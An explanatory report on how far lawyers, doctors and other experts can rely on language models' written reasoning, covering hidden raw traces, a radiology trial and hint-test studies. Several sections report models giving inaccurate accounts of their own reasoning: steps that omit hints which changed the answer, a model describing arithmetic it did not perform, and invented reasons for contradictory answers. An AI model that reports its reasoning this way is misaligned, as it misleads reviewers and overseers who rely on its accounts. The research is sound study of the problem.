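# How far experts can rely on the step-by-step reasoning of language models

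## What a reviewer sees when a model shows its steps

A language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it. Lawyers, doctors and other professionals use these models to draft advice, suggest diagnoses and analyse documents, and the models often give reasoning with their answers. The reviewer is the professional who must then accept, correct or reject the output. How much the reasoning can help the reviewer depends first on what kind of text it is.

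### Where the steps come from

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before, or along with, its answer. The model predicts each new piece of text from the text already written, so only steps that come before the answer can change it. Even then, the model may give the same answer whatever those steps contain. Researchers check for this with step-removal tests, in which they delete or blank out a step, or the fact it depends on, and see whether the answer changes.

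Most language models will write a chain of thought if the user asks them to work through a problem before answering. A reasoning model does this without being asked, because its developer has trained it to write a long chain of thought first. In the usual method, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training reinforces the attempts that end correctly. The resulting text resembles rough working. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. According to OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Reasoning models*, the working can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, which would fill dozens of pages.

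When a user receives an answer and then asks for the reasons, the model does something different from showing its steps. It writes new text with the answer already in its input, and that text will tend to lead to the answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) produced explanations this way for an experiment in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a problem along with the chain of thought and answer of a different model, DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o-mini had not solved the problem itself, and the prompt told it that R1's answer was correct and asked for an explanation that was clear, concise and easy to understand.

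A reviewer may see a raw trace, which is the full chain of thought as the model produced it; a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version shown in place of the trace; or an explanation the model wrote afterwards. "Written steps" is the general term for any stepwise text the reviewer sees.

One response may contain both a summary of the model's thinking and an explanation written as part of the answer. In a sample from Anthropic's documentation, a developer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The response begins with a summary of the model's thinking, three terse lines of division that end at 21. The answer then introduces the Euclidean algorithm again in full sentences. When a reasoning model writes a legal memorandum, the response usually has the same two parts. The memorandum's "Analysis" section belongs to the answer, and the model wrote it after most or all of the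 raw trace.

### What commercial products show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw trace of their commercial reasoning models, but differ in what they offer instead. Much of the detail concerns the API, which other firms use to build products on a model, because hospitals and law firms often use a model through such a product.

Anthropic states that what developers see is "never the raw chain of thought", and no setting returns it. Developers can get a summary instead, which a different model writes and the answering model never receives. On the newer Claude models, the summary is off by default, and several of these models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

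The Claude app shows an expandable "Thinking" section above the response. Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes the contents as a summary, which can break off early if the company's safety systems have flagged something in the reasoning. The page recommends reading the summary as "valuable for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". That claim is too strong, because a reviewer who cannot obtain the raw trace cannot check Anthropic's statement that summarization preserves the key ideas of the thinking.

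Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. In early 2025, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thought process visible. A comment in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes Anthropic's report on the next generation, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: only around 5% of thought processes were long enough to trigger summarization, and users saw the rest in full. Anthropic now gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarizing.

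According to the June 2026 edition of OpenAI's API guide for GPT-5.5, developers likewise cannot see the raw reasoning and get a summary only if they request one. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 generated tokens are reasoning that the developer pays for but does not see. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries with the earlier models o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, ChatGPT similarly uses a summarizer model to review the reasoning and block harmful content before the user sees anything.

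OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, which means anyone may download and run them, and they produce a raw reasoning trace. OpenAI tells developers not to show this trace to end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal instructions the developer meant to keep private. Outside researchers who need raw traces have to use open-weight models like these, so their results often concern text that users of commercial products never read.

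OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, says that a response may begin while the model is still thinking, with more detail to follow. The model may therefore write the first lines of a response before some of the reasoning behind the rest.

Google returns only the final output by default. Developers can switch on "thought summaries", according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, but a summary may be empty, for instance when the request was simple and the model reasoned little. Google charges for the full thoughts but outputs only the summary. In the June 2026 edition of *Gemini thinking*, Google advised developers who got an unexpected response to study the summary to see how the model broke down the task and reached its conclusion.

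The vendor of a third-party product decides what a reviewer sees. It may pass on a summary of the model's reasoning, pass on nothing, or have the model write an explanation into its answer. These three options can look much alike to the reviewer.

### Convincing, correct and true to the process

Readers do not find these texts equally convincing. Bhambri and colleagues showed people five questions with answers and one type of written steps, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale whether they could follow each step without confusion. Raw traces from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46, explanations 4.28 and summaries 4.54. Raw traces also took the most mental effort. The raters were paid members of the public, 25 for each type of text, and the questions were short puzzles about which events overlapped in time, so the figures can't be applied to a consultant reading a differential diagnosis. But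 the direction is plausible. The prompt asked for summaries of under 100 words, and a summary that short reads better than pages of false starts, whether or not it keeps what mattered.

That study also found that readable text was not always useful for training a model. When the team trained four small open-weight models on the different texts, the raw traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four. A program had built a separate set of traces to be correct. Raters found these the clearest, but they were among the worst for training.

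Three properties of written steps need separate names. Plausibility is the degree to which the steps convince a reader, whether or not they are faithful or correct. Soundness concerns content: the facts and rules in the steps are correct, and the conclusion follows from them. Faithfulness is the degree to which the steps reflect what produced the answer. (Usage varies. Bhambri and colleagues asked their raters about "faithfulness" too, but meant agreement with the facts in the question.)

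Professionals tend to treat a person's written reasoning as a record of what that person thought. Medical educators, for example, grade the reasoning in a trainee's notes on the assumption that the notes are a meaningful account of the trainee's thinking. In a preprint narrative review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out that this assumption was already questionable for people and is much more so for language models.

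### One limitation question, answered four ways

An invented case shows how an answer can have some of these properties and lack others. A client suffers an injury, discovers it in month 3, and files her claim 26 months after the injury. The law allows two years from discovery, so the period ends in month 27 and the claim is in time by a month. A lawyer who asks a model whether the claim is in time might receive any of these four answers. The lawyer cannot see what is in the last column.

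| Version | Written steps | Answer | What decided the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | The limit is two years from discovery. Discovery was in month 3, so the period ends in month 27. The client filed in month 26. | In time | The steps |
| Wrong rule | The limit is three years from injury, so the period ends in month 36. The client filed in month 26. | In time | The steps |
| Missing date | The limit is two years. The injury was in month 0, so the period ends in month 24. The client filed in month 26. | Out of time | The steps |
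| User's remark | The same text as for the sound steps. | In time | A remark in the lawyer's question that the claim is surely in time |

With the sound steps, the lawyer checks the statute for the length of the period and the event that starts it, takes the two dates from the client's file, and adds 24 to 3. The results all agree with the steps, which served as a list of things to look up.

The wrong rule is hard to catch because the answer is right. A lawyer who works out the deadline independently will also get "in time", and may stop there. Only comparing the stated rule with the statute reveals the error. The error matters for the next client, who has the same dates but files in month 30. Under the model's rule of three years from injury, her claim would be timely, but the period actually ended three months earlier. The model's steps are faithful, since it applied the rule it wrote down,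 but they are unsound. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a correct final answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

In the version with the missing date, every fact in the steps is true and the arithmetic is correct. The error is the unstated assumption that time runs from the injury. A lawyer will not find it by checking the stated facts, but will find it by checking the statute for the event that starts time running, or by searching the client's file for dates the model left out. Jiang and colleagues report that omission, rather than fabrication, is the dominant failure in long answers generally, and early clinical work has had similar results.

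The user's remark leaves no trace in the steps. They read exactly as sound steps would, so the lawyer can't detect its influence by reading them closely or checking them against the statute and the file. The lawyer would have to run the question again, perhaps without the remark, or with the remark in place and the filing date moved to month 28. If the model still answers "in time" for month 28, the remark is the likely reason. One rerun is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers do this systematically with hint tests, where they add a cue to the question and check whether the model follows it and whether its steps mention it.

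The lawyer's remark did no harm on this file, because the steps are sound and the client may proceed. But the lawyer may come to trust the model on limitation questions and later ask about a claim filed in month 28, again with a confident remark. To conclude that this claim is in time, the model would have to use a wrong rule or a wrong date, or draw a conclusion its steps don't support, and a lawyer with the statute and the file could find the error. For a question as mechanical as a deadline, then, unfaithful steps mostly make it harder to predict the model's next answer. Checking the steps gives less protection on a question of judgement. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis and the model gives a little more weight to the symptoms that fit it, every sentence may match the record and the conclusion may still depend more on the doctor's hunch than on the patient's condition.

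### When the reviewer accepts too much

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. The lawyer who reads the version with the missing date and tells the client that her claim is too late has over-relied on the model. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against contrary evidence or one's own better judgement. The lawyer would show this bias if she had the discovery date in her own notes, had already worked out that the claim was in time, and still deferred to the model. A lawyer who never learned of the discovery date, or had only four minutes for the file, could make the same mistake without this bias.

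An experiment that scores only final answers can miss errors like the wrong rule. It would count a lawyer who accepted that version as having decided correctly, even if she then copied the incorrect three-year limit into a letter to the court.

Professionals and researchers disagree about how experts should use a model's written steps. One view is that the steps help an expert check an answer because they split it into claims she can test one at a time, whereas a bare "in time" would have given her no rule to look up. Another is that the steps can hide what decided the answer, so an expert who finds nothing wrong with them becomes more confident than she should be. A third is that she should go to the statute, the file or the patient's record and spend little effort on the model's reasoning. The disagreement depends on questions that experiments can address: whether the steps affect the answer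 at all, whether reviewers notice a wrong rule or a missing date in fluent text, and how the frequency of such errors changes with the task, the time available and the wording of the question.

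## The view that written steps let experts check the answer

People often judge an argument without asking how its author came to believe it. A judge, for example, knows that a client pays the barrister to argue one side, but still looks up the authorities, compares the stated facts with the evidence and decides whether the conclusion follows. Those who want experts to see a model's written steps hope the experts will check them in the same way.

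### Judging an argument on its merits

If an argument is sound, its conclusion is true, no matter how the argument was produced. In the limitation case, a lawyer who has checked the steps against the statute and the file and found them sound knows that the claim is in time. She can advise the client without knowing whether the model based its answer on those steps or on her own hopeful remark.

The view therefore depends on soundness, while much of the criticism of written steps concerns faithfulness. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a radiology trial that offers direct evidence for the view, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They concede that earlier research found models' explanations unfaithful, and so of little help in verifying how a model reasoned. But a doctor needs to verify the diagnosis, and an explanation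 can help with that even if the model reached the diagnosis another way.

Steps also give the expert specific claims to check that a bare answer would leave out, such as the event from which the model counted the two years. Stefan Feuerriegel, who co-authored the radiology trial, expresses this view in LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026): "A good AI answer is not just correct, but verifiable." *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) divided a diagnostic system's output on 110 cases into 942 separate actions, such as looking something up or proposing a diagnosis, so that physicians could assess the intermediate reasoning.

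*Medical reasoning in LLMs* applies the idea to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose raw trace anyone can read. The paper argues that researchers can evaluate the trace to assess whether the model's reasoning agrees with that of medical experts. Most commercial products show only a summary or an explanation, but this need not be a problem for readers who judge the steps on their merits, because a summary can contain a sound argument even if it leaves out most of the original working.

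The view has two limits that its supporters can accept without giving it up. The first is that checking a model's steps does not reveal relevant facts that the steps leave out. This matters more for a diagnosis than for a deadline. Suppose the steps say that a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the right lung, and conclude that he has pneumonia. Each finding matches the record, but the record also contains an X-ray from eight months ago showing the same shadow, which makes a tumour a serious possibility. The doctor has to find that X-ray by reading the file herself, and the steps may draw her attention away from it.

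The other limit is that experts cannot check some premises. A radiologist with the scan can test the statement that a lesion takes up contrast dye, but a family doctor who has only the written referral must take it on trust. The same goes for a claim about how often a disease presents in a certain way, if the model gives no source. The steps are still useful if the expert treats such premises as unconfirmed and finds someone who can test them.

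All of this assumes that experts check the steps. A reader who finds the steps convincing without checking them gains only confidence, so the case for showing steps depends on what professionals do with them.

### A trial with 101 radiologists

Access to a model that can explain its answers has not always helped doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, alongside their usual resources, and the other half had only those resources. The researchers graded both the diagnoses and the physicians' reasons for and against them. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Because the physicians could ask the model whatever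 they liked, the trial could not isolate the effect of its reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tested the reasoning separately. In late 2025, a market research firm recruited 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to take part online. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. The cases were real and came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge, which normally offers multiple-choice answers, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis. They had no time limit. Only a complete answer counted as correct, so "metabolic toxicity" was not enough when the patient had manganese poisoning.

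The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group worked without assistance, and the other three received advice that GPT-4 had written from the same text and images, with its mistakes left in. The "diagnosis alone" group received a diagnosis that could come with a very brief rationale or a paraphrase of the case. The ranked-list group received five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The steps group received a chain of thought that led to a single diagnosis.

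| Group | Radiologists | Average length of advice | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Gain in accuracy over no assistance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 24 | – | – | – |
| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first item, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Steps | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

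The steps group also did 7.2 points better (0.3 to 14.2) than the group with a diagnosis alone and 9.7 points better (3.2 to 16.3) than the group with a ranked list. The first interval is wide, so the advantage over a diagnosis alone could be anywhere from almost nothing to 14 points.

After the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers, the gain from steps over no assistance fell to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1), and the lead over a diagnosis alone fell to 2.5 points (no interval reported). Steps also raised specialists' accuracy on cases from their own subspecialty by about 13 points over no assistance. Among the 57 general radiologists, the lead of steps over a diagnosis alone just missed statistical significance. Radiologists rated the advice as about equally helpful in every format, so their ratings would not have shown which format was best.

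The radiologists made simulated decisions on textbook-style cases, and the version of GPT-4, from February 2024, was old by the time of the experiment. Spitzer and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and did not assess how much harm the wrong answers would have done. Within those limits, the trial is good evidence that radiologists made better diagnoses when GPT-4 gave its steps.

### Whether the steps helped radiologists catch errors

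Spitzer and colleagues believe that the steps helped because radiologists could better judge when to follow or override the advice. LMU University Hospital likewise reports that step-by-step explanations made physicians more likely to recognize errors, which is true in comparison with the ranked list. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists repeated it in 63.3% of answers if its explanation was correct and in 80.0% if the explanation was faulty. Radiologists in the steps group followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses.

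But radiologists who saw a diagnosis alone followed only 25.0% to 30.6% of the wrong ones, so they caught errors about as well as those who also saw the steps. The difference seems to come from the ranked list, which led radiologists to follow more wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, yet most radiologists gave the first. The comparison is not quite fair, because the list put a wrong diagnosis first in more cases than the other formats did, and some of those mistakes may have been more tempting.

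The radiologists' response to faulty explanations also suggests that they did not check the steps carefully. Every wrong diagnosis in the steps group came with a faulty explanation, so the steps always contained an error they could have found. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more than the 90.8% when the explanation was also correct. They may have noticed the faults and sensibly kept the diagnosis. The trial can't rule this out because it recorded only their final answers, but in other experiments physicians have followed advice that contained errors inserted by researchers.

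Part of the steps group's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out steps and in 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model to hold the correctness of the diagnosis and explanation constant. In that model, radiologists who saw steps had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly as those who saw a diagnosis alone. This suggests that the steps had a benefit beyond the better advice, but it does not show that the benefit came from radiologists catching errors.

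The researchers also did a separate analysis of cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, accuracy was 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with a ranked list, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone and 77.6% without assistance. The steps had no significant advantage, but this is weak evidence against them because the subset was small and had few errors to catch. The percentages fit whole numbers of answers only if it contained eight or sixteen cases, and eight is more likely. With accuracy so high, GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them.

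### Errors passed and correct answers rejected

A reviewer can fail in two ways: by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. The frequency of each depends on the model as well as the reviewer:

- errors passed = P(model wrong) × P(followed when wrong)
- correct answers rejected = P(model right) × P(overridden when right)

P stands for probability. When GPT-4 gave steps, it was wrong in 20 of every 100 cases, and radiologists followed 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses, or about 6 per 100 cases. The table gives the same calculation for each format. Most entries are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues report separate rates for correct and faulty explanations.

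| Format | Model wrong, per 100 cases | Followed when wrong | Errors passed, per 100 cases | Overridden when right | Correct answers rejected, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25 | 25.0–30.6% | 6.3–7.7 | 9.9–18.8% | 7.4–14.1 |
| Ranked list (first item) | 35 | 63.3–80.0% | 22.2–28.0 | 12.3–25.0% | 8.0–16.3 |
| Steps | 20 | 30.4% | 6.1 | 6.0–9.2% | 4.8–7.4 |

Radiologists clearly passed the most errors with the ranked list. The small difference in errors passed between steps and a diagnosis alone comes from GPT-4's error rate, not from the radiologists. If GPT-4 had also been wrong in 25 cases per 100 with steps, and radiologists had still followed 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses, they would have passed 7.6 errors, which is near the top of the range for a diagnosis alone. The two formats differ more in how many correct answers radiologists rejected.

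The ranges can be narrowed because each percentage must come from a whole number of answers. With 24 radiologists and five wrong diagnoses, rates of 25.0% and 30.6% are possible only if two of the five had correct explanations and three had faulty ones. The other splits in these two groups also have only one solution each. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis alone followed 34 of 120 wrong diagnoses and rejected 40 of 360 right ones. Those who saw steps followed 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses and rejected 28 of 368 right ones. Per 100 cases, counting right and wrong diagnoses together, radiologists who saw a diagnosis alone followed 7.1 wrong ones and rejected 8.3 right ones, compared with 6.1 of each for those who saw steps.

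On these counts, radiologists accepted 66.7 right diagnoses per 100 cases when they saw a diagnosis alone and 73.9 when they also saw steps. This difference of 7.2 equals the whole advantage the trial measured. About 4.6 points of it arose because GPT-4 was right more often, and the other 2.6 because radiologists rejected fewer of its right answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, the two groups found the correct diagnosis themselves about equally often per 100 cases, although GPT-4 was wrong in only 20 of every 100 cases in the steps group, compared with 25 in the other.

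So the steps seem to have helped mainly by leading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. The radiologists may have used the steps to confirm those diagnoses, as supporters of the view would hope, or may simply have found the diagnoses more convincing. The trial's results fit both explanations. The trial could also have missed a real improvement in catching errors, because the group given steps saw only four wrong diagnoses.

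In this trial, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. A radiologist in the steps group who accepted all of the model's diagnoses would have scored 80%, higher than the group did. Accepting every diagnosis would still be a poor policy in a clinic, where a single missed cancer may matter more than several correct diagnoses that a doctor took longer to reach.

The formula does not account for such differences in severity or for the time it takes to read the steps. It counts a radiologist who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another as having stopped an error, although the patient is no better off. Like any score based on final answers, it also does not detect when a right answer came from a wrong rule.

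The formula also leaves out what the reviewer would have answered without the model, so a radiologist who independently makes the same mistake as GPT-4 counts as having followed it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording answers before and after the advice. In that study, 46 dermatology physicians answered exam-style questions and then saw an answer from Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, with citations but no steps. Physicians who had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when the model gave it, and those who had first answered correctly kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. A trial of written steps that used these two measures would come much closer to showing whether experts check the steps.

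Finally, the results depend heavily on the model's accuracy. If a model is wrong in only 5 cases per 100 and reviewers follow 80% of its wrong answers, 4 errors get through, fewer than the 6.1 in the steps group. Spitzer and colleagues accept that a ranked list might suit a more accurate model. But reviewers who rarely see a model fail may stop looking for failures, so they may follow a larger share of its wrong answers as the model improves.

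### Steps from reasoning models

GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, wrote its steps because the researchers' prompt asked for them, and they came to about 189 words. A reasoning model's raw trace can be many times longer, and the lay raters recruited by Bhambri and colleagues found such traces harder to follow than summaries or explanations written afterward. The radiology result is therefore weak evidence about raw traces. It may be more relevant to the short explanations that current products put in their answers.

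A more recent study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, tested explanations of that kind. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Jiyoung Song and colleagues had 10 readers evaluate 100 chest imaging cases. In separate setups, two models each gave a diagnosis with a rationale. GPT-5, a reasoning model, worked from descriptions written by radiologists and was right in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o worked from the images and was right in 27%.

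Better rationales made readers somewhat less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71, where a value above 1 means the outcome became more likely). In one case, the model mistook a fibrous tumour of the pleura for a synovial sarcoma and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the mistake. If readers had mainly used rationales to check the diagnosis, they should not have accepted wrong answers so often when the rationale was well written.

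Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). This fits the claim that experts can test an argument that less experienced readers would have to take on trust. However, the study had only 10 readers, and AuntMinnie does not report separate figures for GPT-5's and GPT-4o's rationales.

In a larger trial with GPT-5, doctors more often ignored good advice than followed bad advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, written cases with images. The assisted group answered before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. They corrected 85 of the 178 responses where they had been wrong and GPT-5 was right. After a wrong suggestion, they changed only 1 of 69 correct responses to an incorrect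 one. Because participants did not make more than half of the corrections GPT-5 offered, written steps could help by making right answers easier to accept. But the trial compared GPT-5's suggestions with no assistance, so it cannot show whether steps would do this.

None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to see a reasoning model's answer with or without its steps, the comparison Spitzer and colleagues made for GPT-4. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), researchers had reasoning traces but chose not to show them to the primary care doctors, largely because the traces were too long to review before seeing patients. The paper also argues that just giving physicians the traces is unlikely to improve their diagnoses, because the model's confidence in its traces did not predict whether it was right. This argument is indirect, because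 a doctor can find an error in a trace however confident the model was. For example, if the trace wrongly rules out a drug reaction because the patient takes no medication, the doctor can correct it from the medication list.

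## The view that written steps can hide what decided the answer

A doctor can correct a wrong drug history in a model's written steps because she can see it. But something the steps never mention, such as a hint in her own question, may have decided the diagnosis. If she then finds no errors in the steps, she will trust the diagnosis more, even though it didn't depend on them.

### A convincing account of an answer reached another way

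Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out this view in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They accept that a chain of thought often improves a model's answers and makes the model easier to work with, but they object to treating the chain as an explanation of why the model answered as it did. In the revised edition, Barez and colleagues (2026) call the core problem "misplaced trust". They warn that a medical model's steps could justify a recommendation while omitting a spurious correlation the model relied on, and that a legal model's steps could mask a bias learned from its training data.

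Barez and colleagues use a causal test for whether an explanation is faithful. Each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps and not on some other factor, and the steps must disclose every critical factor. The steps don't have to record every computation inside the model. Barez and colleagues also list soundness, but not as a strict requirement.

Proponents of this view trace the problem partly to how language models work. A model carries out many computations in parallel before it writes each token, but a written argument can follow only one line at a time. They cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. After the model answered, the researchers asked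 how it had got the result, and it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

The evidence for this view goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). In one experiment, the example questions in the prompt always had the correct answer in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both very old models, often picked that option for the next question. Their steps never mentioned the pattern, and when it led to a wrong answer, the models argued for that answer in detail. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. As the forum essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the experiment tested a simple account in which the question shapes the steps and the steps alone shape the answer. That account failed because the pattern changed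 the answers without appearing in any of the steps.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the answer stopped changing halfway through, the rest of the chain was probably written after the conclusion was fixed. They cautioned that these later steps may still correctly describe how the model reached its answer, and that steps that do affect the answer may leave something out.

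Barez and colleagues also estimated how often researchers rely on steps as explanations. They collected 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or safety argument depended on the steps being a true account of the model's computation. The same applied to 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 in law and finance, though 13 papers are too few to conclude much about a field.

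### How the hint test works

Turpin's experiment has since become a standard procedure, the hint test. It usually runs as follows:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say B.
2. The researcher asks the question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model does not switch to C, the case drops out. If it does switch, the researcher takes the hint to have changed the answer.
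4. For the cases that remain, a judge, usually another language model, reads the steps and records whether they mention the hint.

The result is a single rate:

- acknowledgement rate = (cases where the hint changed the answer and the steps mention it) ÷ (all cases where the hint changed the answer)

Suppose a researcher tries 100 questions, the model switches its answer on 40 of them, and its steps mention the hint in 10 of those 40. The acknowledgement rate is 25%, and 30 of the 100 answers depended on a hint that a reader of the steps would not learn about.

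The most cited figures come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, published in 2025 by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. The steps of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both are reasoning models from early 2025, so the figures do not describe current products. Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding models for correct answers made their steps somewhat more faithful, but the gains soon levelled off.

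Other researchers got different rates with similar methods. Chua and Evans, whose results Barez and colleagues report, found that DeepSeek R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, only 7%. This suggests that training a model to reason at length makes it more likely to mention outside influences in its steps, though R1 still omitted the hint in 41% of cases. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran the test on over 9,000 cases and likewise concluded that models systematically underreport what influenced them.

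### Twelve open-weight models

The largest of these comparisons, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from two academic benchmarks, one covering 57 subjects and the other graduate-level science. It used the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata and information the model ought not to have. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

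How often the steps acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When a user's suggested answer had changed the model's answer, the steps acknowledged it in only 53.9% of cases, compared with 79.4% for information the model should not have had. The lower rate is a concern for professionals because lawyers and doctors often mention their own opinions in a question and seldom include information the model should not have.

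The acknowledgement rate does not measure how often a model follows hints. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) gives the number of answers each model switched under five of the hints, so readers can calculate how often each model switched without acknowledging the hint. Each model answered 2,490 questions with hints.

| Model | Switched to the hinted answer | Acknowledgement rate | Switched without acknowledgement, share of all hinted questions |
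|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 12.1% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 16.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 have nearly the same acknowledgement rate, but R1 gave about twice as many answers with an unacknowledged influence because it followed hints about twice as often. Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the lowest acknowledgement rate, yet Qwen3.5-27B gave slightly more answers with an unacknowledged influence. The last column is therefore more useful to a reviewer than the acknowledgement rate. Its figures are not error rates for professional work, because every question contained a hint towards a wrong answer.

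Young also searched for keywords in the raw traces and the answers that followed, and found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of answers. If both figures cover the same cases, the trace mentioned the hint and the answer did not in at least about 59% of them. Young concludes that the models recognize the influence internally and systematically suppress it in their answers, but a keyword count can't establish that. An answer is shorter than a trace and serves a different purpose, so it may omit the hint for the same reason that a person writing a memo leaves out most of her rough working.

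The gap matters to a reviewer whatever its cause. In the limitation case, a trace might include the line "the user is confident that the claim is in time", which would prompt the lawyer to rerun the question without her remark, but the memorandum would probably omit it. The acknowledgement rates for traces describe text that commercial products mostly withhold, and Young's figures do not cover summaries.

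### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful steps in ordinary questions with no planted false hints, which are closer to real work. They asked models to compare two things, then reversed the comparison. For example, they asked whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. If a model answers "yes" to both, its answers contradict each other, and at least one set of steps supports a wrong answer.

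The team built 7,400 such pairs from facts about places, people, books and films, and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. Among the ten main models, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for thinking to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. DeepSeek R1 had 5.3%. A later edition of the paper gives lower rates, up to 13% in some production models and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The team left out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI had never shown their raw traces. All of the models tested are now old.

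In one pair of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 to one version and 23 times out of 25 to the reverse, giving different release dates for the same film to support each answer. Further investigation showed that the model did not know when the film came out. More thinking did not always help. When allowed 64,000 tokens instead of about 1,000, the same model produced 551 unfaithful pairs, or 7.4%. It had more often declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller allowance, but under the larger one it sometimes went on to invent reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

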